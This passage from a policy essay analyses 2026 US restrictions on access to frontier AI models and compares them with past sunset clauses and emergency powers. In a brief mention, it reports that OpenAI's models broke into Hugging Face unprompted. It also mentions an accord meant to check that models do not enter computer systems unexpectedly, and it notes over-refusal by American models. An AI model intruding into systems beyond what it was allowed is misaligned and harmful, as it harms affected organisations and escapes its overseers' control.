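- It works with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic gave no end date for any of these commitments. The Commerce Department also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep them. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. They represented a customer with a grievance, but the letter's closing paragraph, which they quote, supports their account.

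Anthropic also had commercial reasons to keep its promises. It had recently filed to go public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that officials could switch its models off again, might deter investors.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick had sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs an export licence for something. The Commerce Department had regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the law journal Just Security. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

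Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two main powers the department cited. One is a rule against exports that would help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied the rule to foreigners from every country and did not explain what these intelligence services would use the models for.

The other power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The letter had no expiry date, so the controls would have continued if nobody had acted, despite being called interim.

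On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent the department 12 questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether it had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. They also asked what would have to happen for it to lift the restriction, and who would decide.

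According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision. He said they didn't need to, because an "is informed" letter does not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He may be right about the letter, but that leaves open whether the Commerce Department could use its power over emerging technology without the consultation that power requires.

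A person who sends a request to a model on Anthropic's servers may not be receiving an export at all. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its source code or its weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that the export rules don't cover. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore calls the government's probable position "a considerable stretch".

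The government could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, as Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules still don't count giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

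Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, which is that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as any that helped someone build cyberattack tools. That would justify controls on those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also need to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers.

In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. The bill is reasonable evidence of that, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

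Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, asked a federal judge in Washington on June 23 to strike down the order and said it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. It also argued that Fable's answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

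Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its law firm noted in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on any of the arguments, so the department could send the same kind of letter again on the same uncertain legal basis. Short restrictions are hard to challenge because the customer loses interest in the case once the service returns. In June, that happened a week after Legion sued.

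### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models in June without a legal order. It had been showing the models to officials for about a month, and its talks with them had started before Anthropic's shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the launch with Lutnick on June 24. Two days later, the company released the models to about 20 partners.

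Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the arrangement more mildly, as a preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which doesn't say that OpenAI needed the government's approval. Altman's comments suggest that Axios' account was more accurate, since he wrote on X that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

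OpenAI agreed to government approval of customers because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks. It rejected such approval as "the long-term default" because this keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. But it wanted to work with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", so it was willing to have a regular review.

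On July 7 OpenAI announced that it was widening the preview to users worldwide, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026). The public launch on July 9 ended the preview after 13 days. Later that month Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each shown officials a model before the public could use it.

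### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that officials had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it.

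Trump's order makes the hacking tests classified, and Axios reports that the threshold for a covered model is classified too. The secrecy is plausibly meant to keep developers from aiming just below the threshold and foreign hackers from learning from the tests what American officials fear most. But the order does not classify the framework, which deals with matters such as confidentiality, nondisclosure and the choice of partners. When Axios asked about this, a White House official said the government was not going to "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified.

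Axios expected the framework to cover which trusted partners would get early access. In August the public and much of the industry still did not know who the partners were or which models the framework would apply to. A hospital or software company that wanted to become a partner therefore had no published criteria to meet and could not tell whether a competitor was already on the list. Smaller AI developers had a similar problem, since only participating companies would learn the details, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

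Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, which was still secret in mid-October. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the framework, and notes that officials had largely left out open-source developers.

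Secrecy also makes it harder to know how long the arrangement will last. The framework could include an expiry date or a review, but outsiders would have no way to find out. Outsiders would also struggle to notice if officials later extended the framework from hacking to other dangers, such as biological weapons.

American allies were also waiting to see the rules. Britain had a particular interest because it had tested Fable before launch. The June controls had applied to foreigners from friendly and hostile countries alike, and Trump's order gives foreign governments no role in testing. British testers therefore have no guaranteed place in the American system, although companies can still invite them.

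Five Democratic senators asked for clearer rules on the same day the White House announced that the framework was finished. In their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they gave the administration 30 days to explain how it decides to impose, narrow or lift a restriction, and how a company can contest one. They accepted that officials may have been responding to real dangers in June. They worried most that customers who can't predict whether an American model will stay available will choose a Chinese one.

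The senators' best example only partly supports their argument. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests. Those refusals came from the developers' own safeguards, though the senators suggested that developers might be overcorrecting out of fear of the government.

### The disputed role of Gold Eagle

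In his June order, Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. According to the announcement, its job is to collect reports of flaws from companies and agencies, check them, decide which are most urgent and coordinate repairs. This avoids the waste of several organisations using AI to find the same flaws in the same software.

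On July 17 CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also decide who got new AI models. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report, companies would need approval from a central government body before bringing partners into a launch. That would have included the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

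The official documents don't support CNBC's report. The White House announcement contains nothing about choosing who gets models, and in Trump's order the clearinghouse and the selection of partners are separate tasks. But the same departments are responsible for both, so officials could easily have discussed them together. CNBC's sources may have described a plan that never became policy.

There is better evidence that the government had some influence on the choice of partners. In June it approved customers for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Even after the export controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more of its American and foreign partners.

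Anthropic's October rules for Mythos applicants suggest that the government has a narrower role than CNBC described. They provide for government review only in the tier for testing critical systems. Anthropic also aims to answer individual applicants within two days, which would hardly be possible if officials still had to approve every partner. The government may have other ways to object to a customer that are not in the rules.

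### The September accord

In September, leading AI companies signed a further agreement with the administration, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX discussed how to carry it out, and the White House announced deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will check that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review whether the company is keeping to the accord.

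These milestones address the danger that models will do harm without anyone asking them to, as OpenAI's did in July. None of them concerns who may use a model, and all the dates are start dates. So there is no sign that the accord has replaced the June order's arrangements for early access and trusted partners, or given them an end date. It adds a second set of commitments, all of which a company could keep without changing who gets its models.

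### How voluntary the arrangement is

Administration officials fear that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will use the models for cyberattacks, and Kessler told Congress that the June controls were based on the government's own assessment of the risk. Early access lets officials test a model, and lets companies that run power grids or banks repair their systems, before attackers have it. Even critics accept much of the administration's case. The five senators wrote that the government "cannot be passive" as models gain such abilities.

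The State Department rejected the idea that the restrictions undermined American leadership in AI. It told Combs that dominance in technology and protection of critical technology "are not mutually exclusive" (*OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*).

The administration also insists that participation is voluntary, and a developer that ignores the framework breaks no law. But in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in Trump's order. He ran the bureau that had applied the June controls, so companies had good reason to take the remark seriously. Lutnick also made participation sound less voluntary. In a post about the end of the controls, quoted in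 CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Companies have other reasons to cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI had shared models with government testers long before June, and OpenAI was discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before Fable's shutdown. A company may also prefer an early review to a recall after millions of people are using its model. The threat of export controls probably matters most for a developer that thinks the government's judgement is wrong and would otherwise release its model.

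Anthropic's objection is about procedure. In its June 12 statement, it supported a government power to block unsafe releases if that power came from a statute and the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, it asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all leading developers. Equal treatment was contentious because the government had reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Pentagon had also blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. A published standard would have made it easier to dismiss the suspicion that officials acted out of spite, which these events do not prove.

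FIRE objects to the power itself. Coleman called the government's role a "power grab" that would leave a few people in control of an extraordinarily powerful means of expression, without democratic accountability. His concern also applies to private companies, which choose their users without any public process. But a customer turned away by one company can try another, which doesn't help if the same officials influence every company's list of users.

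Several critics with experience of security policy would keep government reviews but make them more predictable. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" and complained that the bureau that stopped Fable was also letting companies sell advanced AI chips to China. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government has no standard way to evaluate models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem, so it falls back on emergency export controls and private pressure.

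Kessler told the House that he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of frontier models, but he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". In July, the Congressional Research Service described Congress's choice as whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing of certain models before release. Members had already proposed legislation to require it.

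## Which institutional features decide whether an arrangement ends

Neither the American wiretap law CALEA nor the blurring of civilian GPS was given an end date, but CALEA is still in force and the blurring ended in 2000. Whether a measure has an expiry date therefore can't alone explain whether it ends. The table adds five other features that might matter. A substitute here is either another way for shut-out users to get what they want or another way for officials to achieve what the measure did.

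| Arrangement | If nobody acts | Who decides | Who bears the cost | Who gains if it continues | Substitutes | Openness of the rules | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key escrow | Fails, because companies must build it | White House and companies | Software companies and users | FBI and NSA | Encryption without escrow | Policy public, cipher secret | Ended in 1998 |
| Export controls on strong encryption | Ends yearly | President and Commerce Department | Software exporters | NSA and FBI | Foreign products | Public | Mostly ended in 2000 |
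| Patent secrecy orders since 1979 | Each ends after a year | Agency that asked for the order | Inventors | Defence agencies | Unknown in most cases | Law public, reasons secret | About 6,500 in force |
| Other export controls under declared emergencies | Ends yearly | President | Exporters | Commerce Department and security agencies | Vary by product | Public | Permanent law took over in 2018 |
| CALEA | Continues | Congress and the FCC | Phone and internet companies | FBI and police | Encrypted messaging | Public | In force, with wider scope |
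| Temporary PATRIOT Act powers | Ends | Congress | People whose records the FBI collects | FBI and NSA | Subpoenas | Largest use secret until 2013 | Narrower from 2015, lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 | Ends, after a transition | Congress | Foreign targets and people who write to them | Intelligence agencies | Individual court orders | Law public, some rulings secret | Law lapsed, surveillance continues |
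| GPS blurring | Continues | President | Civilian users | Military, but little by 2000 | Correction services; regional jamming | Policy public, code secret | Ended in 2000 |
| Chemical-plant programme | Ends | Congress | Owners of chemical sites | CISA and the main industry groups | None for watch-list checks | Public | Lapsed in 2023 |
| Pathogen rules | Continues | Congress and two departments | Laboratories | Regulators, and the public if the rules work | Natural sources for a few agents | Public | In force |
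| 2014 research pause | Continues until officials adopt a policy | White House | Virologists | Critics of the experiments | Non-federal funding | Public | Review process took over in 2017 |
| GPT-2 | Continues | OpenAI | Outside users | OpenAI, but little | Independent copy | Release stages public | Ended within nine months |
| Restricted cyber models of 2026 | Continues | Anthropic and OpenAI | Unvetted users | The developers and vetted users | Rival and public models, in part | Partly public | Recurs with each model |
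| Export controls of June 2026 | Continues | Commerce Department | Anthropic and its customers | Commerce Department | Other models with the same ability | Private letter | Ended after 18 days |
| Early access under Executive Order 14409 | Continues | President, agencies and developers | Developers and shut-out users | Officials and trusted partners | Earlier testing agreements | Framework unpublished | In force |

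Eight of these fifteen arrangements continue if nobody acts, and four of the eight ended anyway.

### How many votes it takes to end a measure

The difference between the defaults is easiest to see in votes. These numbers assume that all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote.

| How the measure ends | House | Senate | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expiring law lapses | 218 against renewal, or | 41 against ending debate | Can also veto the renewal |
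| Congress ends a declared emergency | 218, and | 51 | Signs |
| Congress ends a declared emergency over a veto | 290, and | 67 | Opposes |
| Congress repeals a permanent law | 218, and | 60 to end debate | Signs |
| Congress repeals a permanent law over a veto | 290, and | 67 | Opposes |
| The president or a company withdraws its own measure | None | None | Acts alone, or has no role |

Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can block a renewal. Either house can also let an expiring law lapse, but repealing a permanent law requires both houses.

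A president who wants to keep a declared emergency in force needs only 34 senators, or 146 representatives, to uphold a veto. But when a law is due to expire, a Senate minority of roughly the same size can end it by blocking its renewal.

Unlike ordinary bills, resolutions to end an emergency have special deadlines that let a simple majority reach a final vote in each house, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2020). Opponents of an emergency therefore don't need 60 votes in the Senate, but the president can still veto the resolution. Under the original act, the president had no veto over these resolutions, so 218 representatives and 51 senators were enough. Since the act was changed following a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, opponents have needed 290 representatives and 67 senators to override a veto.

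The House Transportation Committee's *ANS to H.R. 3988* (2024) would have reversed the default, so that an emergency ended unless the president renewed it by executive order and Congress enacted a resolution approving the renewal. A majority in either house could then have ended an emergency by voting against the resolution.

The legislative calendar can matter more than the number of votes normally needed to renew a programme. Senator Rand Paul alone blocked renewal of the chemical-plant programme, because the Senate needed unanimous consent to act before its recess. The lapse of section 702 was closer to the standard case, in which a majority refuses to renew, since 218 representatives voted against the last extension.

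A president can revoke an executive order, and a company can open a restricted model to the public, without a vote. Whoever runs such an arrangement can therefore end it very easily, but it is very hard for anyone else to do so. If a president wanted to keep Executive Order 14409, Congress would have to pass a law to end it, probably over a veto.

### When an expiry date matters

The chemical-plant programme and the pathogen rules are the best evidence that it matters whether a restriction ends or continues when Congress does not act. Both had almost unanimous support in the House, but only the chemical-plant programme had an expiry date, and it lapsed. Surveillance law shows the same pattern. Congress narrowed the PATRIOT Act's phone-records power when it came up for renewal, but it has never reopened the central duty in CALEA, which has no expiry date.

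Patent secrecy orders are the clearest counterexample to this explanation. Each order ends after a year unless somebody renews it, a shorter term than Congress usually gave the chemical programme, yet thousands remain in force. The agency that asked for the order decides whether the national interest still requires it, and renewing it takes the agency almost no effort. Renewing the chemical programme required the agreement of legislators who had other business and, in Paul's case, another bill to bargain for. Declared emergencies also end every year by default, but the president who uses the emergency powers can renew the declaration with a notice.

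An expiry date therefore seems to restrain a measure mainly when someone other than the measure's user has to renew it. Even then, the activity can continue after the law expires if the drafters included a generous transition rule, as with section 702.

A restriction that continues by default is less secure than it appears if the executive no longer wants it. Congress did not have to vote to end GPS blurring. Officials had concluded that it was no longer worth keeping, and the president had the power to end it.

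### Industry costs and substitutes

From the end of 1996, civilian encryption was on the same Commerce Department list as machine tools and powerful computers, and the legal basis for controlling all of them was the same declared emergency. The department freed most encryption exports in January 2000, but the wider system became permanent. Since the legal basis and the default were the same, neither can explain the different outcomes.

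Software companies were well organised, and a House majority supported a bill to relax the controls. The companies also faced hundreds of foreign competitors. Other exporters had allies in Congress too, so the availability of similar foreign products looks like an important part of the explanation. But software companies had both political support and foreign competition, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. It is also easier to remove one item from a control list than to abolish the list.

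Inventors under secrecy orders are in a much worse position than software companies were. Few private inventors receive an order, and they rarely have a trade association to speak for them. This fits the idea that a restriction lasts longer when its burden falls on scattered individuals.

But organised industry doesn't always get what it wants. Phone companies were few, rich and used to dealing with regulators, and they still had to build wiretap access into their networks. The chemical industry wanted its programme to continue, but it ended anyway. Industry support seems to have mattered most for key escrow, where the government needed companies to design and sell products, and they could refuse without a vote in the legislature.

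Substitutes weakened the case for blurring GPS, controlling encryption and holding back GPT-2, but they did not end restrictions immediately. Services that corrected the GPS blurring were widespread five years before it ended, and officials took nine years to remove three *Brucella* species, which are common in wildlife, from the pathogen list. Someone with authority has to notice that a restriction has become pointless and then act to end it. President Clinton scheduled yearly decisions on GPS blurring from 2000, but he exempted encryption from the procedures for considering whether a technology was available abroad.

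Substitutes available to officials may matter as much as those available to users. Congress let the PATRIOT Act powers lapse in 2020, when the FBI could get many of the same records by subpoena, and the Pentagon stopped blurring civilian GPS signals once it could jam GPS in a single region. The intelligence agencies have no comparable substitute for section 702, and its supporters have spent months trying to restore it.

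### Secrecy and organisations that depend on a measure

Congress kept renewing section 215, the legal basis for the phone-records programme, unchanged while the programme was secret. It ended the bulk collection at the first expiry date after Edward Snowden's leak revealed it. A court ruling also helped, but the case could hardly have developed as it did without public knowledge of the programme.

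Openness alone does little to end a restriction. Anyone can read CALEA or the pathogen rules, and both remain in force. Secrecy can even help end a measure that needs voluntary cooperation. Customers for the Clipper chip had to trust a cipher they could not inspect, and the government could not make them buy the chip.

A measure also creates jobs, budgets and habits, and the people who have them usually want it to continue. This describes the surveillance agencies well. But the chemical programme lapsed even though it had a dedicated staff, regulated thousands of sites and had strong support from the companies it inspected. The blurring of GPS signals also ended, although companies that sold GPS corrections presumably earned some of their money from it. Dependence on a measure may matter more after it lapses. CISA has since lost most of its chemical security staff, so fewer people remain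 to argue for the programme.

### The ratchet hypothesis

The economist Robert Higgs set out the ratchet hypothesis in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) to explain the growth of the American government in the twentieth century. In this model, government grows steadily before a crisis, expands suddenly during it and shrinks afterwards. It then resumes its steady growth from a higher level than it would have reached without the crisis. This last comparison matters because a government that was already growing will be larger after any crisis, even one that had no lasting effect.

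Higgs argued that government does not shrink fully after a crisis, mainly because new agencies and legal precedents survive and because people who lived through the crisis have become used to the idea that government may use such powers. He also thought that governments in a crisis prefer commands to taxes because commands hide their cost. Under a draft, for example, nobody adds up what soldiers lose by being underpaid, whereas a tax appears on a bill. Access restrictions fit this account well, since a secrecy order costs the Treasury very little and the inventor bears the loss.

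The statistical evidence is mixed and mostly concerns government size. Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori found that World War II produced a substantial upward ratchet in American taxes and transfers. *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2024) found that the effect of military spending on later fiscal policy depends partly on economic booms. The most relevant test for access arrangements, *War and the growth of government* (O'Reilly and Powell, 2015), covered all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that wars permanently expanded the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government.

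The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib (2014), objects that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the rich world. This is good evidence that crises don't explain all government growth, but Higgs did not claim that they do. Hall and Yonk (2025) note in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* that the framework leaves room for other causes.

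In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made a deeper criticism, that the ratchet theory has no mechanism that would let emergency powers grow but not shrink. They also thought it made implausible assumptions about the people who agree to such powers, because sensible people who could predict a ratchet would presumably refuse or demand limits in advance. They attributed the long rise of presidential power more to technology and population change than to repeated emergencies, and pointed out that individual rights may have grown over time too.

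They were writing mainly about constitutional rights and how far courts should defer to the executive. Declared emergencies do have the mechanism they found missing, because a president can declare one alone, but opponents may need two-thirds of both houses to end it. The military patent board's practice of keeping an order in place while any part of an application is classified works similarly. But people do sometimes demand limits in advance, as the Australian opposition did in 2003.

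Powers have returned to their earlier level in several cases, contrary to the claim that they never do. Britain cut its limit on detention without charge from 28 days back to 14. The chemical programme ended, and the United States has not deliberately added error to civilian GPS for 26 years, even after September 11.

Easy renewal explains the growth in patent secrecy orders better than crisis does. When the Korean War emergency finally ended, agencies renewed 3,300 orders, fewer than the 3,435 in force in the summer of 1951. The total then roughly doubled, even though no emergency was prolonging the orders.

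The hypothesis better describes what presidents can do alone. The emergency over Iran has lasted since 1979, and export controls continued under successive emergencies before becoming permanent law. Hall and Yonk describe a newer version of the hypothesis by Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm, in which China and the United States each treat the other's measures as a new crisis, leaving each less opportunity to relax its own. That could help explain why concern about China made it easier to pass a permanent export law in 2018, although a real and continuing threat would have had the same effect.

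Posner and Vermeule also doubt that a ratchet is necessarily bad. In a 2004 reply to a critic, they suggested that people might support more security in exchange for a moderate loss of liberty simply because they have reassessed the tradeoff. The pathogen rules are a good example, since few people would want to return to the law of 1995, when owning plague bacteria was legal.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

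Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, accepted that governments need extra powers after a terrorist attack and tried to design a system in which those powers would run out. Under the plan that Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed, the executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not in session. After that, each renewal would need a larger majority. Applied to the US Congress, with everyone voting and an initial term of two months, the numbers would be:

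| Term | Share needed | House votes | Senate votes | Opponents who could end it in one house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | Majority | 218 | 51 | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| Months 3 and 4 | 60 percent | 261 | 60 | 175 or 41 |
| Months 5 and 6 | 70 percent | 305 | 70 | 131 or 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent | 348 | 80 | 88 or 21 |

Ackerman expected this to change behaviour well before the last step. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers carefully. Legislators who fear looking weak can vote yes at first, when their votes make no difference, and change sides later with their reputations intact. In a shorter version for The American Prospect, Ackerman wrote that the exact percentages were not essential.

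The plan also addresses two problems that ordinary sunset clauses often leave open. The first is secrecy, since a president who needs 80 percent support has more reason to hide embarrassing facts. Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees and give those committees immediate access to all documents. The second is replacement, in which a government lets one emergency expire and declares another the next day, as it could with export controls. To prevent this, the majority needed to declare a new emergency would fall only gradually after the last one ended, from 80 percent to 70 after two months and so on.

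The rule gives odd results when applied to actual votes. The House vote for a three-year renewal of section 702 in April 2026 was 235 to 191, or 55 percent, so it would have failed at the second step. The Senate's 80 to 16 vote in 2020 to renew the PATRIOT Act powers would have passed the highest step, as would the House vote for the chemical programme. Yet the PATRIOT Act powers lapsed because the two chambers never agreed on a text, and the chemical programme lapsed because the Senate never voted. Requiring rising majorities would stop measures that divide legislators, but popular ones could still lapse by accident.

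Ackerman's proposal for a vote every two months, with a rising majority required, would suit some dangers badly. He was thinking of mass detention after an attack, where the need fades within months and each extra week does more harm to innocent people. The danger from plague bacteria does not fade like that. Chemical companies already disliked extensions of a year or so, and such frequent votes would be far worse for them. A milder version, with terms of several years and a modest increase in the majority, might work better for technology controls, but none of these cases tests it.

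The rule would not cover most of the arrangements in the first table, because no legislature regularly votes on them. Ackerman considered a constitutional amendment hopeless in the United States but thought Congress could adopt much of the design by ordinary law. Congress would still have to decide which executive orders and agency letters counted as emergency measures.

### What general studies of sunset clauses found

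Two studies have tested whether expiry dates make laws easier to pass. *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) used a random sample of 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 31 percent had some time limit, and 13 percent of those became law, compared with 5 percent of the permanent bills.

The raw gap could be misleading, because a legislator may add an expiry date when a bill is in trouble, and some temporary bills may be routine extensions that pass easily. Fagan and Bilgel therefore looked for a factor that would affect whether a bill had an expiry date but not otherwise affect its chances of passing, and chose the number of children the legislator had. They estimated that an expiry date raises a bill's chance of passing by 60 percent on average, and by about 20 percent for the bills that had one.

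These estimates are best read as relative increases. Adding an expiry date to a permanent bill with a 5 percent chance of passing would then raise that chance to 8 percent, and the temporary bills would have passed about 11 percent of the time without their expiry dates, instead of 13 percent. Most of the raw gap would therefore come from other differences between the bills. The estimates also depend on family size having no other connection with legislative success, which is hard to be sure of because family size may be related to age, religion or party.

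In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) ran a public opinion experiment in which 1,639 American adults, recruited online, each read one proposed health law. The law concerned either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and had a liberal, neutral or conservative slant. It either had no expiry date, expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, or expired after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked. This made 18 versions, each with about 91 readers.

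Expiry dates did not increase support overall, but they did increase support for the conservative laws, mainly because liberals became more willing to accept them. Conservatives did not become more willing to accept the liberal laws. Readers also thought Congress would be less likely to keep a failed law if it had an expiry date. That expectation is rather optimistic given the early PATRIOT Act renewals.

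The overall result is more reliable than the comparisons within political groups, because the study had enough participants to detect a modest overall effect but too few for those comparisons. Underhill and Ayres also did not correct for running many tests. Liberals rated the goals of both laws as more important than conservatives did. None of these goals concerned security, and the participants were not legislators.

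The two studies are compatible. An expiry date may help a bill by giving a few legislators something to bargain for, as in Australia, without making the public like the bill more. Neither study followed laws past their expiry dates. Some evidence on what happens then comes from American states, many of which began in the 1970s to review their agencies on a fixed schedule and close those that legislators did not renew. A survey that Underhill and Ayres cite found that 12 states later gave up the reviews. The reviews took too much time and money, attracted heavy lobbying and closed fewer agencies than legislators had hoped.

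### Limits of the comparison

Even if each of the six features is only present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations. The table has 15 arrangements, so most combinations have no example.

Several possible causes usually changed at the same time, as they did when the encryption controls ended. Comparing pairs of cases can rule out some explanations. The export controls shared a legal basis, for example, so that basis can't explain differences in their outcomes. But these comparisons rarely leave only one explanation.

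A restriction becomes well known when a rich industry fights it, a newspaper exposes it or someone sues, so the cases on this list may exaggerate how much lobbying, leaks and lawsuits matter. The RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) has a related problem, since it chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already using them as models for AI.

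Vermeer's study also suggests a feature missing from the table, which is whether the restricted technology is a physical thing or information. Governments can control physical things much more easily. The pathogen rules concern vials and freezers, while encryption software and GPT-2 could spread as files. This difference might explain some of the apparent effect of defaults or substitutes, but there are too few cases to tell how much.

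## How the lessons apply to repeated restricted releases of frontier AI

Most of the older restrictions covered something that changed slowly, such as a satellite signal or a list of chemicals. A restricted AI release covers a single model, and so far Anthropic has launched a better Mythos model within three months each time. People who could not use the old model usually can't use the new one either. When Mythos 5 arrived in June, ordinary business customers got the guarded Fable 5 instead, as the law firm Paul Weiss (2026) noted. An end date for the restriction on Mythos Preview alone would have done little for those customers.

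### A 180-day limit applied to Mythos

Suppose a law had let developers restrict each model for at most 180 days. For the Mythos models, the dates would have been:

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Days until the next Mythos model | End of the 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | 63 | October 4, 2026 |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | 84 | December 6, 2026 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | 69 | February 28, 2027 |
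| Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | No successor by December 5 | May 8, 2027 |

By October 4 Anthropic had launched two successors to Mythos Preview. A time limit longer than 84 days would not have expired for any of these models while it was still the newest. By December 5 the restriction as a whole had lasted 242 days, and the law would never have required Anthropic to justify it.

Some outsiders would still have wanted the older model, Mythos Preview. It can turn software flaws into working attacks, which Fable's safeguards are meant to prevent, so a freelance security tester might prefer it to the newest public model. But customers never receive a copy of the model, so Anthropic could have met the deadline by switching it off, ending the restriction without giving anyone access. To be useful, a time limit on each model's restriction would also have to require the developer to keep the model available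 for some time after the restriction ends.

Rosenquist, in *Mythos Frontier AI Model Restrictions are Lifted*, suggests something like an "N-1" rule, under which the latest models are restricted and the previous generation is open. Under this rule, Mythos Preview would have opened on June 9, after 63 days and eleven weeks before anyone could download a comparable model. Each restriction would last until the developer released its next model, so a company could extend a restriction by delaying that release.

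Alternatively, a single time limit could cover the whole tier, starting on April 7 and not restarting with each launch. On October 4, Anthropic would then have had to justify restricting every Mythos model, including Mythos 5.1, which was 33 days old. This would address the problem of repeated restricted releases, but if the restrictions were not renewed, the newest and most dangerous model would become available along with the older ones.

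A time limit on the tier also needs a definition of the tier, or a developer could restart the limit by renaming its programme. The test for replacement also applies here, so the tier is the same if the same people still can't use the same abilities. By that test, Anthropic's move from Project Glasswing to applications on October 6 eased the restriction but did not begin a new one.

### Where the historical comparison breaks down

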